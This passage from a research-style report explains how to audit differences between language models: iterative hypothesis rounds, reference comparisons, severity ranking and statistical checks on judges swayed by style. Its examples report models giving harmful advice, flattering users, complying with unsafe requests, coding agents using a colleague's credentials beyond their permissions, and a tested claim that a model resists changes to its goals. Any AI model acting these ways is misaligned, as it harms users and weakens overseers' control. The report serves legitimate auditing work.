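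The new qualities go through the same checks as the old ones, and an extra step removes any that repeat earlier ones. If the classifier still gets more pairs wrong than the minimum needed for a round (usually 20), another round follows, up to a fixed limit.

In the comparison of Llama 3 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, going from one round to three reduced the classifier's errors on the 839 test pairs from about 263 to 165. The later rounds therefore found differences that the first had missed, but Dunlap and colleagues report little gain after three to five rounds.

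Accuracy measures how well the qualities identify the models, so it can improve through style alone. Some qualities in the final lists were substantive, such as whether a model makes risky suggestions without considering their drawbacks (for writing prompts) and whether its code handles errors (for science and programming prompts). The published lists don't show whether these came from the first round or a later one.

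Very strong stylistic differences can also end the search early. When Dunlap and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a larger Llama model on mathematics problems, they ran only one round. It produced five qualities, all about how the solution was presented, including headings, notation and the amount of detail in each step. These qualities were enough to identify the right model in 97.1% of the 218 test pairs, leaving about six errors. Under the usual rule, that would be too few to justify a second round.

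### An example with two rounds

Suppose two models answer 200 questions about investments. Model B gives the shorter answer with fewer headings in 160 pairs, and Model A does so in 24. The remaining 16 pairs show no clear difference in style. Model B also recommends a riskier investment than Model A in 40 of the 200 pairs, spread evenly across the three groups.

In the first round, the proposer receives 20 random pairs. On average, B's answer is shorter and has fewer headings in 16 of them, and gives riskier advice in 4. The proposer reports "Model B gives shorter answers with fewer headings", which becomes the baseline description.

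The baseline identifies B correctly in 160 pairs, leaving 40. The proposer receives 20 of these in the second round. They again contain about 4 cases of riskier advice, but none in which B has the shorter, plainer answer. With the strongest competing pattern gone, the proposer can now report "Model B recommends riskier investments".

Model A gives the shorter answer in about 12 of the 20 remaining pairs. The proposer needs the baseline description as well as these pairs, because otherwise it might report this pattern as a new finding, although it is false for the models as a whole.

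The judge then tests the new hypothesis on a fresh set of 200 pairs drawn from all kinds of answer, because the leftover pairs are unrepresentative. If it picks B in 40 pairs, A in 6 and neither in 154, the frequency is 0.23, the accuracy is about 0.87, and the frequency difference is 0.17.

The outcome changes if B gives risky advice only in its short answers. All 40 cases are then among the 160 pairs that the baseline explains, so the second round includes none of them. The classifier correctly identified which model wrote these answers, but the description "shorter, with fewer headings" doesn't cover the advice in them. The second round could miss much of the retrained Qwen's harmful advice this way, since nearly all its answers are short.

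An auditor can guard against this by drawing half of the second batch from the explained pairs and asking what else differs. If B gives risky advice only in short answers, 40 of the 160 explained pairs show it, so that half will contain about 2 cases. These pairs also have the obvious difference in length, so the auditor has to rely on the instruction to keep the proposer from reporting length again.

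### Subtracting a reference comparison

The strongest method uses a second comparison to find out which differences to expect without the behaviour of interest. The easiest option is to compare a model with itself. The auditor collects two sets of answers from the same model, using random sampling so that they vary, and runs the full procedure on them. Any systematic difference in the report must be due to chance or made up.

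*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) applies this check to a method that compares models' internal activity. Because the method is designed to pick up small differences, there was a concern that it would find some where none existed. The researchers ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the signal it uses to identify real differences did not appear. The same check would take little work for a proposer that reads answers.

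Two copies of a model have the same style, so this reference can't remove the stylistic effects of retraining. To remove them, the auditor needs a harmless model whose style has changed in the same way. For the retrained Gemma, the auditor could train the original model on the unrelated Alpaca conversations without the 500 examples about gender. For the retrained Qwen, the auditor could train the original on prudent financial advice written in equally short answers.

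Call the original model A, the suspect model B and the reference R. Let $D_{X,Y}(h)$ be the frequency difference of hypothesis $h$ when it names X and the other model is Y. The difference beyond the reference is

$$E(h) = D_{B,A}(h) - D_{R,A}(h).$$

Kempf and colleagues' figures for the retrained Qwen are 0.73 for shorter answers and 0.034 for harmful advice. If a reference model scored 0.70 for shorter answers and 0 for harmful advice, subtracting its scores would leave 0.03 for length and 0.034 for harm, so harmful advice would rank slightly higher.

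The uncertainty separates them further. With frequency $f$ and $n$ pairs, the standard error of $D$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{f-D^2}{n}}.$$

With 500 pairs, the standard error is about 0.024 for length and 0.008 for harmful advice. If the reference comparison is about as uncertain for length, the two errors combine to about 0.035, so the remaining 0.03 could easily be chance. The 0.034 for harmful advice is more than four standard errors from zero.

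The auditor can also compare B with R and leave out the original. If R matches B's style well, length and headings will hardly differ, and the proposer will be more likely to mention the advice. This comparison affects which hypotheses the proposer generates, whereas subtraction only corrects their scores afterward.

A reference can also remove too much, just as conditioning on length hid most of the gap in investment warnings in Han's test. The auditor should therefore read the subtracted findings and keep any that describe a difference that could cause harm.

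Training a reference also requires access to the original model and some idea of the suspect model's training data, which an outside auditor may lack. An easier option is to compare the suspect model with several existing models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that gives the proposer one model's answer along with answers from several others. The proposer must list features that appear in the first answer and none of the others, or in all the others but not the first. This would usually exclude headings, because most chatbots use them. It would also exclude a dangerous habit if even one of the other models had it.

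These methods are partial precedents, but neither measures how much a reference with a matched style improves a proposer's report.

### Style under new names

A proposer forbidden to mention length can still describe a model as "less thorough" or say that it "gets to the point". VibeCheck encourages such restatements by instructing the proposer to find finer versions of existing qualities. It suggests "Use of Exclamation Points" as a possible addition to a list that already includes enthusiasm. An auditor who adopts VibeCheck should replace such examples with substantive ones, such as whether a model complies with a dangerous request.

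Dunlap and colleagues found that new qualities were often redundant, and their extra step for removing repetitions missed some. The final list of seven qualities for science and programming prompts included "Engagement and Enthusiasm", "Interactivity and Engagement" and "Tone and Enthusiasm".

Comparing the judge's scores finds repeated hypotheses better than comparing their names. Pope and colleagues have the judge score the same set of answers on every hypothesis that passed, then calculate the correlation between each pair of hypotheses' scores. They use these correlations to group similar hypotheses, and an auditor can use them to compare each new hypothesis with the baseline. If the baseline already includes "shorter" and "less thorough" gets nearly the same scores, "less thorough" adds little.

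This check is unlikely to discard a rare harm. The judge found the retrained Qwen's answer shorter in about 78% of pairs and its advice harmful in 3.4%. Even if every harmful answer were also shorter, the correlation between the two verdicts would be only about 0.1. But the check would also keep a narrow stylistic habit, such as exclamation marks in birthday messages, because it too would correlate weakly with the baseline. A common substantive difference that usually appears in short answers could correlate strongly with length, so the auditor should read some answers before deleting such a difference.

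### Invented differences

Each round leaves fewer real differences to find, but the proposer can always write another hypothesis. Pope and colleagues' proposer had to write one for each group of prompts. For the model trained to forget Harry Potter, it wrote 135 hypotheses on the Persona prompts, and none passed.

Some of the failed hypotheses would have alarmed an auditor. One was that the forgetful model stresses its autonomy and generally rejects others' attempts to change its goals. This hypothesis had an AUC of 0.567, too low to pass. It was as specific and plausible as many that passed, so only the test could distinguish it from a real finding.

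Methods that use language models to search for patterns of behaviour often report false findings. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false, for several such methods. Without a statistical filter, the rate was between 40% and 95%. The paper studied single models instead of pairs, so the rates for comparisons may differ.

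They then used half of the queries for the search and half to test its findings. A filter with a target of 10% false findings lowered the false-finding rate to about that level for every method, but it also reduced the number of true findings by an average of 36%.

Rare harms are probably among the findings most at risk, because they leave the least evidence. Extra rounds increase this risk, because a filter requires stronger evidence as the number of hypotheses grows. The standard version of the filter also needs a maximum number of hypotheses in advance, which an auditor working in rounds can't easily predict. Madras and colleagues' DISCO method uses the number actually tested, and it made more true discoveries with the same target.

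An auditor can get fewer invented differences by allowing the proposer to report that it finds no more, as Google DeepMind did with its agent. Comparing a model with itself also suggests when to stop. If a new round on the two models produces no more passing hypotheses than a round on two sets of answers from one model, further rounds will probably add little except invented differences.

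## Ranking findings by safety relevance instead of frequency

Sorting findings by frequency or frequency difference puts the most common habit first, which left the retrained Qwen's harmful advice near the bottom of the list. Other sorting rules depend on what a finding is about.

### How interesting a finding would be

Kempf and colleagues also rated each hypothesis for interestingness, meaning how much attention the difference would deserve from a practitioner or researcher if someone confirmed it. Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4) each gave a score from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the three. The raters saw one hypothesis at a time, along with examples that deserved a 1, a 3 and a 5. Their instructions gave five criteria:

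- **Impact:** the difference would matter for safety, reliability, capability, the product or scientific understanding.
- **Novelty:** it is surprising.
- **Specificity:** it predicts a clear difference under clear conditions.
- **Breadth:** it applies to a meaningful range of prompts.
- **Actionability:** it suggests a next step, such as a targeted test.

The raters had to assume the hypothesis was true, because accuracy and frequency already measure the evidence for it. They also had to mark down anything vague, obvious or "purely stylistic (unless clearly impactful)".

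The penalty for style seems to work, since the six published hypotheses about the two Gemini releases were all about presentation and scored between 1.0 and 2.33. The table shows how each rule ranks the six published hypotheses about the retrained Qwen, with interestingness scores in brackets.

| Hypothesis about the retrained Qwen | By frequency | By frequency difference | By accuracy | By interestingness |
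|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter answers | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 (1.67) |
| Often invents facts | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 (3.33) |
| Gives counter-intuitive or harmful advice, often simplified or overconfident | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1= (4.33) |
| Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1= (4.33) |
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 5= | 5 | 1 | 5 (2.67) |
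| Uses more pronouns that refer back, and promotes aggressive growth strategies | 5= | 6 | 5 | 3 (3.67) |

Sorting by interestingness improves the ranking by moving brevity from first place to last. But the hypothesis that states the harmful advice most plainly stays in fifth place, below one that begins with pronouns. Only sorting by accuracy puts the harmful-advice hypothesis first. Accuracy doesn't depend on what a finding is about, so that order also places brevity above invented facts.

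One reason is that safety is only part of what the interest score measures. The instructions list it as one of several kinds of impact, and impact is one of five criteria. To score 5, a finding must be "non-obvious" as well as important. Dangerous advice is among the first things an auditor would worry about, so the finding probably scored lower on novelty. The breadth criterion may also have counted against it, which would mean that frequency still affected the score.

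The other reason is wording. Three raters gave the language-model proposer's version of the harmful-advice hypothesis an average of 2.67 out of 5, and the longer SAE version 4.33. The longer version is also slightly broader, which could justify part of the gap. Kempf and colleagues suggest that framing harmful advice as a shortcut or simplified solution may explain why the SAE method's hypotheses about Qwen scored higher on average (2.71 against 2.24).

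Invented facts show the same effect on a smaller scale. This finding scored 3.33 for Qwen but 4.0 for the retrained Gemma, where the proposer had added that the false information was detailed and often confident. Elaborate descriptions still seem to score higher than plain ones, even though the raters were instructed not to reward writing style or verbosity. An auditor who sorts findings by interestingness is therefore partly sorting them by how the proposer writes.

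### Top-three lists

The lists of three findings that Google DeepMind published for its pairs of Gemini models have a similar weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the findings in each list from nearly 50. One it chose was that, when asked for a fast way to calculate Fibonacci numbers, the older model multiplies matrices and the newer one uses a method called fast doubling. The same list included the findings about emojis and suicide helplines.

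Another list put the extra line break next to the newer model's compliance with unsafe requests. An auditor would want to read about the compliance long before the line break.

The choices make more sense given that the agent was asked for differences valuable to an AI researcher, who may well enjoy learning about the Fibonacci method. Some of the other choices could matter to users too. For example, one model gave every story about a brave professional a male hero, often named Elias Thorne. The lack of female heroes could be a form of bias, which is easy to overlook in a list of curiosities like the name.

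People also disagree about what is interesting. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared people's and language models' ratings of mathematics problems. The models broadly agreed with people on average but did not reproduce the variety in people's opinions. If the same holds for audit findings, averaging three models' ratings could suggest a consensus that the report's readers wouldn't share.

### Relevance to a stated goal

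An auditor can instead state what the comparison is for. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the proposer a goal along with the two bodies of text. For example, if the texts are patients' reports on two drugs, the goal might be to compare side effects, and a good finding would be that patients on one drug mention paranoia more often.

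Each hypothesis received a relevance rating of 2, 1 or 0. If the goal is to learn how the writing style of high-scoring essays differs, "write in first person" scores 2. "Use the word 'I'" scores 1 because it only hints at the style, and "argue for abortion" scores 0 because it concerns the content.

Three of the researchers rated 400 hypotheses on 100 problems without knowing which ones the proposer had been given the goal for. Giving it the goal raised the average rating from 1.20 to 1.68 and reduced the share of irrelevant hypotheses from 32% to 12%. The raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but each rater's scores showed the improvement.

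Another of their tests is closer to the problem of style crowding out substance. They built pairs of text collections that differed in two ways, one more conspicuous than the other. For example, one collection might be entirely in English and mostly about sport, and the other entirely in French and mostly about art. If the goal was to compare topics, the correct answer was sport, and the language was a distraction. A system using GPT-4 as proposer found the correct answer in 27% of 300 problems when it was given the goal, compared with 15% when it wasn't.

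Stating a goal therefore helps when there is a more obvious difference, but the system still failed in most cases. The system returned whichever hypothesis best separated the two collections, and the difference in language applied to every text, so the goal probably helped by keeping the proposer from suggesting it.

On real texts, Zhong and colleagues considered relevance before they tested the evidence. They chose 21 of 3,296 findings, all with a relevance of 2, and paid people to check them against new texts. Thirteen held up, including the finding that Donald Trump's speeches on immigration call illegal immigrants criminals more often than Barack Obama's do. The gap was only 9 percentage points, so this finding could easily have ranked low on a list sorted by frequency difference.

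For an audit, the goal might be "I want to know whether Model B is more likely to harm its users or other people". For the retrained Qwen, the harmful advice and the invented facts would probably both score 2 for relevance. That score separates them from a remark about headings, but it doesn't show which of the two is more serious.

### Rating severity separately from evidence

Some researchers already sort findings by possible harm. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models' internal activity and had thousands of features to examine. They had Claude Opus describe each feature and answer yes or no to whether it related to harmful content or behaviour, then prioritised those marked "yes" for manual analysis.

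The researchers set a low bar for a "yes". In one example in the instructions, a feature that responds to health advice about avoiding gluten, dairy or sugar counts as harmful. They wanted to miss as little as possible, and they argue more generally that missing a feature in a safety audit is worse than raising a false alarm.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't rank the harmful findings. Lim and Neo (2026) used finer ratings in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* to study coding agents that exceed their instructions. For each scenario, a judge determined whether the behaviour occurred, such as an agent using a colleague's credentials after its own had failed. The judges also considered severity, both how flagrant the behaviour was and how consequential. A more general judge scored how far the agent had overstepped and how serious the results were, each from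 1 to 10.

The three agents' average scores for overeagerness were only 1.38 to 1.53, because about seven sessions in ten scored 1. Agents used the colleague's credentials in between 1 and 6 of every 100 sessions, and an average over all sessions hides something that rare. If a share $f$ of answers has severity $s$ and the rest have severity 1, the average is

$$1 + f(s-1).$$

If all other answers score 1, a behaviour of severity 10 in 3.4% of answers gives an average of 1.31, while a trivial fault of severity 2 in 40% of answers gives 1.40. Because averaging ranks the trivial fault higher, the auditor should rate how bad a behaviour is when it occurs, not how bad the average answer is.

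These precedents suggest a rule with four steps:

1. Rewrite every hypothesis as a plain claim about one behaviour, have the judge test it again, and merge claims that mean the same.
2. Rate how severe each claim would be if true, without showing the rater its frequency or accuracy.
3. Require a minimum accuracy, such as 70%, along with a statistical test. Claims that fall short go on a separate list for retesting.
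4. Sort the remaining claims by severity, and use frequency only to order claims of equal severity.

The first step removes most of the advantage of elaborate wording. If two versions still receive different ratings, the auditor can use the higher one, because overlooking a harm is worse than reading one more finding.

Four levels of severity are probably enough:

- **Level 4:** the behaviour could contribute to serious injury, a ruinous loss or a crime, or the model deceives people or evades their control.
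- **Level 3:** it could mislead someone about an important decision, or treat some groups of people worse than others.
- **Level 2:** it makes answers less useful.
- **Level 1:** it changes only the presentation.

A finer scale would suggest more precision than the raters have. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models by safety under twelve versions of the judge's instructions. The safest and least safe models almost always kept their ranks, but some in the middle moved. A rater can probably tell a level 4 finding from a level 1 finding whatever the exact instructions, but a difference between 3.3 and 3.7 may mean nothing.

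### The rule applied to the retrained Qwen

The table applies the rule to four findings about the retrained Qwen, with severity levels assigned here for illustration. The last row is an invented false alarm. The figures for growth strategies come from the hypothesis that also mentions pronouns, so a real audit would need to retest the growth strategies claim on its own.

| Finding | Severity if true | Frequency | Accuracy | Severity × frequency | Place under the rule |
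|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives harmful advice | 4 | 3.4% | 100% | 0.14 | 1 |
| Invents facts | 3 | 39.1% | 71.3% | 1.17 | 2 |
| Promotes aggressive growth strategies | 3 | 3.4% | 82.4% | 0.10 | 3 |
| Gives much shorter answers | 1 | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.83 | 4 |
| Hides that it is an AI (invented) | 4 | 4.0% | 55.0% | 0.16 | Retest |

Under the rule, harmful advice ranks first and brevity last. The invented claim applies to 20 of 500 pairs and identifies the right model in only 11 of them, so it goes on the list for retesting despite its severity. The invented facts pass narrowly and would also need a retest if the minimum were 75%, which is a good reason to keep the findings on that list instead of deleting them.

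Multiplying severity by frequency would rank invented facts first, brevity second, and the harmful advice below even the false alarm. Brevity is about 24 times as frequent as the harmful advice, so the advice would need a severity rating about 24 times as high to overtake it. On a scale from 1 to 4, the highest rating is only 4 times the lowest. Starting the scale at 0 would give brevity a score of 0, but a common minor fault could still outrank a rare and serious one.

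Risk analysts multiply the probability of a harm by its size, which works when both numbers measure what they are supposed to. A finding's frequency and severity level should not be multiplied this way because neither is a reliable enough measure. Severity levels don't measure amounts of harm, and nobody has shown that one case of ruinous advice is only four times as bad as a missing heading. The frequency depends on the auditor's prompts, and real users may ask for financial advice much more often.

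A small percentage can also affect many people. If a company's customers sent a million prompts like these every day, 3.4% of the daily answers would be 34,000. The auditor should print the frequency next to each finding so that readers can make this calculation.

### Stylistic findings that belong near the top

Some changes in style deserve a high severity rating. As with hedging, a difference matters if it would change what a sensible reader does.

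For example, the retrained Gemma stopped saying that it was an AI and could not give medical advice, and commercial models have changed in the same direction. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models from several companies, three times each. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Between Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, it fell from 57.2% to 2.1%.

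An ordinary comparison could easily miss a drop that size. If 3% of the prompts were medical, the lost disclaimers would show up in fewer than 2 of every 100 pairs, and the proposer might describe them as "a more direct tone".

How serious it is for a model to drop disclaimers depends on what else it tells users. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so a model without disclaimers may still give that advice. They also didn't measure whether users were harmed. For medical images, they found that more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers, which may make the loss less dangerous, but they argue that even an accurate model is no substitute for a professional. Level 3 seems reasonable for a model that drops the disclaimer but still tells people to see a doctor, and level 4 for one that drops both and sounds certain about doses.

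An auditor who reports only the overall disclaimer rate would miss large differences between subjects. The 2022 model gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake could poison someone.

Suppose the finding "Model B hedges less" applies to 300 pairs, 12 of them about medicine. The auditor should read those 12 before rating the finding. If Model B has only dropped needless hedges, the finding belongs at level 1. If it now omits real uncertainty about a medicine, the auditor should list that as a separate finding at level 3 or 4. Findings about brevity need the same check, because a model that writes a seventh as much may have left out warnings.

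Flattery is probably the most important case, because it can look like ordinary friendliness. OpenAI's testers noticed the tone of the GPT-4o update but did not flag its sycophancy. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting good test results over the testers' sense that something was off. OpenAI later linked the sycophancy to risks involving mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

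A proposer might describe the update as "warmer and more supportive", which a rater would put at level 1. To check whether the warmth is harmless, the auditor can look for pairs in which the user is wrong, angry or about to do something rash. If the new model supports the user in those pairs too, the finding becomes "Model B endorses harmful plans", at level 4.

### The auditor's preconceptions

A severity scale reflects the auditor's own ideas about what is dangerous, but the comparison was supposed to reveal what nobody had thought of. The list of harms that Jiralerspong and Bricken gave their rater, for instance, doesn't mention flattery, even though their paper uses GPT-4o's sycophancy as an example. A rater would have had to file it under "deception or manipulation" or the last item, "any other concerning behavioral patterns".

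If the auditor applies the scale only after the proposer has finished, a harm that the scale overlooks will rank too low but still appear in the report. Giving the proposer a goal is riskier because it can keep the proposer from reporting a difference at all. Zhong and colleagues designed their test to reward the proposer for ignoring the difference in language. An auditor who uses a goal should therefore also run the comparison without one, and read the level 1 findings for anything that seems out of place.

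A language model that rates the findings also has preconceptions about safety. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models as judges of safety and found them unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their own. A carefully written scale may therefore have little effect. One way to check is to add an unusual rule, such as rating every missing allergy warning at level 4, and see whether the ratings change. If they don't, a person should do the rating, which is realistic because the SAE method in Kempf and colleagues' comparison generated only 40 hypotheses per pair of models.

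### Frequent minor harms

Sorting by severity can also give too low a rank to a mild problem that affects nearly everyone. A model that makes small mistakes in a third of its answers may do more total harm than one that gives terrible advice in one in a million answers. The effects of mild flattery could add up for a person who talks to the same model every day.

Frequency orders findings only within a severity level, so the auditor can add a short second list of the most frequent findings at level 2 or above. For the retrained Qwen, invented facts would top this list and harmful advice the main one, so neither would hide the other. Brevity would appear on the second list only if the auditor found that the short answers left out something useful. Someone choosing a model for everyday work may reasonably read the second list first.

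### Alarming findings that are false

The most serious objection is that sorting by severity brings false alarms to the top. Suppose a proposer writes 40 hypotheses about style, of which 36 are true, and 10 about dangerous behaviour, of which 2 are true. Overall, 76% of the hypotheses are true, but 80% of the ones the reader sees first are false. After a few such reports, the reader may stop taking the warnings seriously.

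The minimum accuracy and the statistical test are meant to prevent this. If they let through 80% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones, an average of 1.6 true alarms and 0.8 false ones would remain. That is much better, but about one in three alarms would still be false.

Limiting false findings across the whole report doesn't solve this, because the false discovery rate that Madras and colleagues control is an average over everything a method reports. If a report has 50 findings and 5 are false, the rate is 10%, but all 5 could be among the 8 most severe. The auditor should therefore test the level 4 findings separately and read the answers behind each one before raising an alarm. For the retrained Qwen's harmful advice, that would mean reading 17 pairs.

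## Checking the findings and testing the procedure on planted differences

A corrected report can still contain false findings and miss true ones. An auditor can check a finding by testing it on answers the proposer has not read. Checking for omissions is harder because it requires a pair of models whose difference the auditor already knows.

### A blinded test on new answers

Pope and colleagues split the prompts into two parts before the proposer reads anything. The proposer reads answers to one part, and the judge later scores answers to the other. All answers to the same prompt stay in the same part, so the judge never scores a near-copy of something the proposer has read.

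The judge sees each answer without knowing which model wrote it and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. Each hypothesis gets between 80 and 400 ratings, split evenly between the two models' answers.

A Mann–Whitney test then ranks all the scores and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of such a lopsided ranking if the hypothesis were useless. The test uses only the ranks, so a generous judge and a harsh one can give the same result.

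Among 135 useless hypotheses, about seven would have a p-value below 0.05 by luck. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M} \times 0.05.$$

That hypothesis passes, along with every hypothesis above it in the list. With 135 hypotheses, a single true finding needs a p-value below 0.00037, but if 50 hypotheses pass, the weakest only needs a p-value below 0.0185. The procedure aims to keep the average share of false findings below 5%.

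The results also depend on the judge. For the model with ten edited facts, an average of 29.3 hypotheses per prompt set passed with a Qwen model as the judge, 16.7 with GPT-5-nano and 14.0 with a small Gemini model. All three judges ranked the three altered models in the same order, from most changed to least. An auditor can therefore trust this ranking more than the number of findings.

### Why a rare behaviour fails this test

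The retrained Qwen gives harmful advice in 3.4% of its answers, so a hypothesis that names this difference gets an AUC of only 0.517, barely above the 0.5 of a useless hypothesis, even if the judge recognises every case.

Pope and colleagues give a formula for the number of ratings $N$ needed to detect a gap of $\Delta = \mathrm{AUC} - 0.5$:

$$N \gtrsim \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{3\Delta^2}.$$

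The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and depend on how strict the test is and how often it should detect a real gap. For a threshold of 0.00037 and an 80% chance of detection, the numerator is about 17.8. Detecting a gap of 0.12 then takes 412 ratings, while a gap of 0.017 takes about 20,500, which is fifty times the most that Pope and colleagues used.

The formula assumes that few scores are equal. If the judge gave every harmless answer the same score, about 1,000 ratings would be enough. Real judges rarely do this, and every accidental difference between two harmless answers adds noise.

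Kempf and colleagues' judge avoids most of this noise because it reads both answers and can mark the hypothesis as applying to neither. If its verdicts were coin flips, the chance of the same 17 unanimous results on the harmful advice would be about 1 in 131,000. Twelve unanimous verdicts would be enough to meet the threshold of 0.00037, and at this frequency the auditor could expect 12 from about 350 pairs.

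The rank test therefore works well for habits that affect most answers, while checking for a rare behaviour requires a judge that can set aside the pairs where it doesn't occur.

### How style can confirm a claim about values

The coin-flip calculation rules out luck, but the judge could still have picked out the retrained model by its style. The retrained Qwen gave the shorter answer in 94.2% of the pairs that differed in length. If the judge had noticed something vaguely reckless in 17 such pairs and blamed the shorter answer each time, it would have named the retrained model all 17 times with a probability of $0.942^{17}$, or about 36%.

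A common finding can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the hypothesis is "Model A is more cautious than Model B", and A writes long answers with headings while B writes a single paragraph. A judge may associate length and careful organisation with caution and rate A's answers as more cautious, even where both models recommend the same thing. The hypothesis would then pass easily. Hiding the models' names or using new answers would not prevent this, because each model's style would still be visible.

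The judge's instructions may add to the problem. Kempf and colleagues' judge can call a close pair a tie only after applying four tie-breaking rules, one of which favours the answer with more consistent evidence. When neither answer is clearly more cautious, a long, orderly one probably gives the judge more evidence to cite. Nobody has measured whether this rule changes the results, but an auditor looking for rare behaviour could easily drop it and let the judge answer "neither" more freely.

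### Evidence that style sways judges

*Inside the Unfair Judge* defines a judge as biased if its average score changes when only the surface of an answer changes. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models this way. Each judge chose the better of two answers with the same content, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain prose. In other pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

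| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Kempf and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as their judge. Two people who read 30 of the formatted pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The order of the answers hardly mattered, with a bias of at most 0.04, so the usual precaution of swapping the order would not correct the preference for formatting.

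Soumik asked which answer was better overall, and formatting may have less influence on a narrower question. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges which of two answers was safer. In one test, the answers were identical except that one began with an apology. In their example, the model apologises and says it can't respond, but then writes the requested tweets about chemtrails. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the apology almost every time, while Command R usually preferred the original. When the two answers came from different models, adding the apology to one answer changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points.

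In those comparisons between different models, rewording answers to make them longer changed the win rates by less than 2.5 points. This is some evidence against the example about caution, at least when the judge is assessing safety and the extra length adds no content. Apologies are a clearer danger. If Model A apologises and then complies while Model B complies at once, a judge could easily confirm, mistakenly, that A "refuses more dangerous requests".

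Style can also hide harm from safety judges. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. People who labelled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. But when the answers were rewritten as stories, the share of harmful answers missed rose from 12% to 36% for one safety judge, from 50% to 70% for another, and from 2% to 12% for a third. A fourth judge was slightly better at catching harm in stories, and bullet points made little difference to any of them. Only 50 of the answers were harmful, so the smaller changes reflect just a handful of answers.

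These judges are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. The judges differ so much from one another that an auditor should test the one in use.

### Rewriting the answers and judging them again

The auditor can check whether a finding depends on style by having a language model rewrite both answers in one plain style and then running the judge again. This takes less compute than rewriting every answer for the proposer, because only the pairs behind an important finding need to be rewritten.

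*RealMath-Eval* (2026) used this check to test whether language models had graded students' mathematical solutions badly because the presentation was untidy. The researchers took 72 solutions that the judge had misgraded by a large margin and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the reasoning. The judge still made a large error on 88.9% of them, so untidiness was not the main cause.

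Swapping the styles gives more information. The auditor has Model A's answers rewritten in B's style and B's answers in A's, then asks the judge about all four versions. Suppose the average scores for caution are as follows:

| | In A's style | In B's style |
|---|---|---|
| What A said | 80 | 45 |
| What B said | 75 | 40 |

Without the swap, the auditor would see only the 80 and the 40, a gap of 40 points. A's content scores only 5 points higher than B's when both are in the same style (within each column), while A's style scores 35 points higher than B's on the same content (within each row). The finding "Model A is more cautious" therefore mostly reflects style. A gap of 35 points within the columns would have supported the finding.

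The rewriting model will also change things that nobody asked it to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had a model turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and it also tended to correct the spelling. Comparing a review with its rewritten version would then measure the effect of spelling as well as sentiment. Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to where it started, and compare the two rewritten versions. If $y$ is an answer from Model A, $r_B(y)$ is that answer in B's style and $S$ is the judge's score, the effect of A's style is the average of

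$$S\big(r_A(r_B(y))\big) - S\big(r_B(y)\big).$$

Both texts have now passed through the rewriting model, so its tidying affects both and largely cancels out. The 80 in the table should therefore come from A's answers rewritten into B's style and back, and the 40 from B's answers rewritten into A's style and back.

This works if the rewriting model makes the same unwanted changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score equally whatever the style. Changing length probably violates the first condition. A model that shortens an answer may delete a warning about side effects, which it can't recover from the shortened text when it lengthens the answer again. Swapping only formatting and tone at first is safer.

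### What rewriting distorts

Rewriting often changes how certain an answer sounds. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) tested models that check scientific claims. The model that rewrote the claims often added hedges before numbers, turning "30%" into "roughly 30%", even though it was told to preserve the meaning. Human annotators often disagreed about whether a rewritten claim still meant the same thing. This is a particular problem for findings about caution, because a rewriting model might add hedges to a reckless answer and make the two models being compared look alike.

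Rewriting may also change opinions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared people's revisions of their essays with GPT-5 mini's revisions of the same essays. The model moved the essays a long way in a common direction, even when told to make minimal edits, while people's changes were smaller and went in various directions. If the same happens to the answers in an audit, rewriting could move both models' answers towards the same view and erase a real difference in values.

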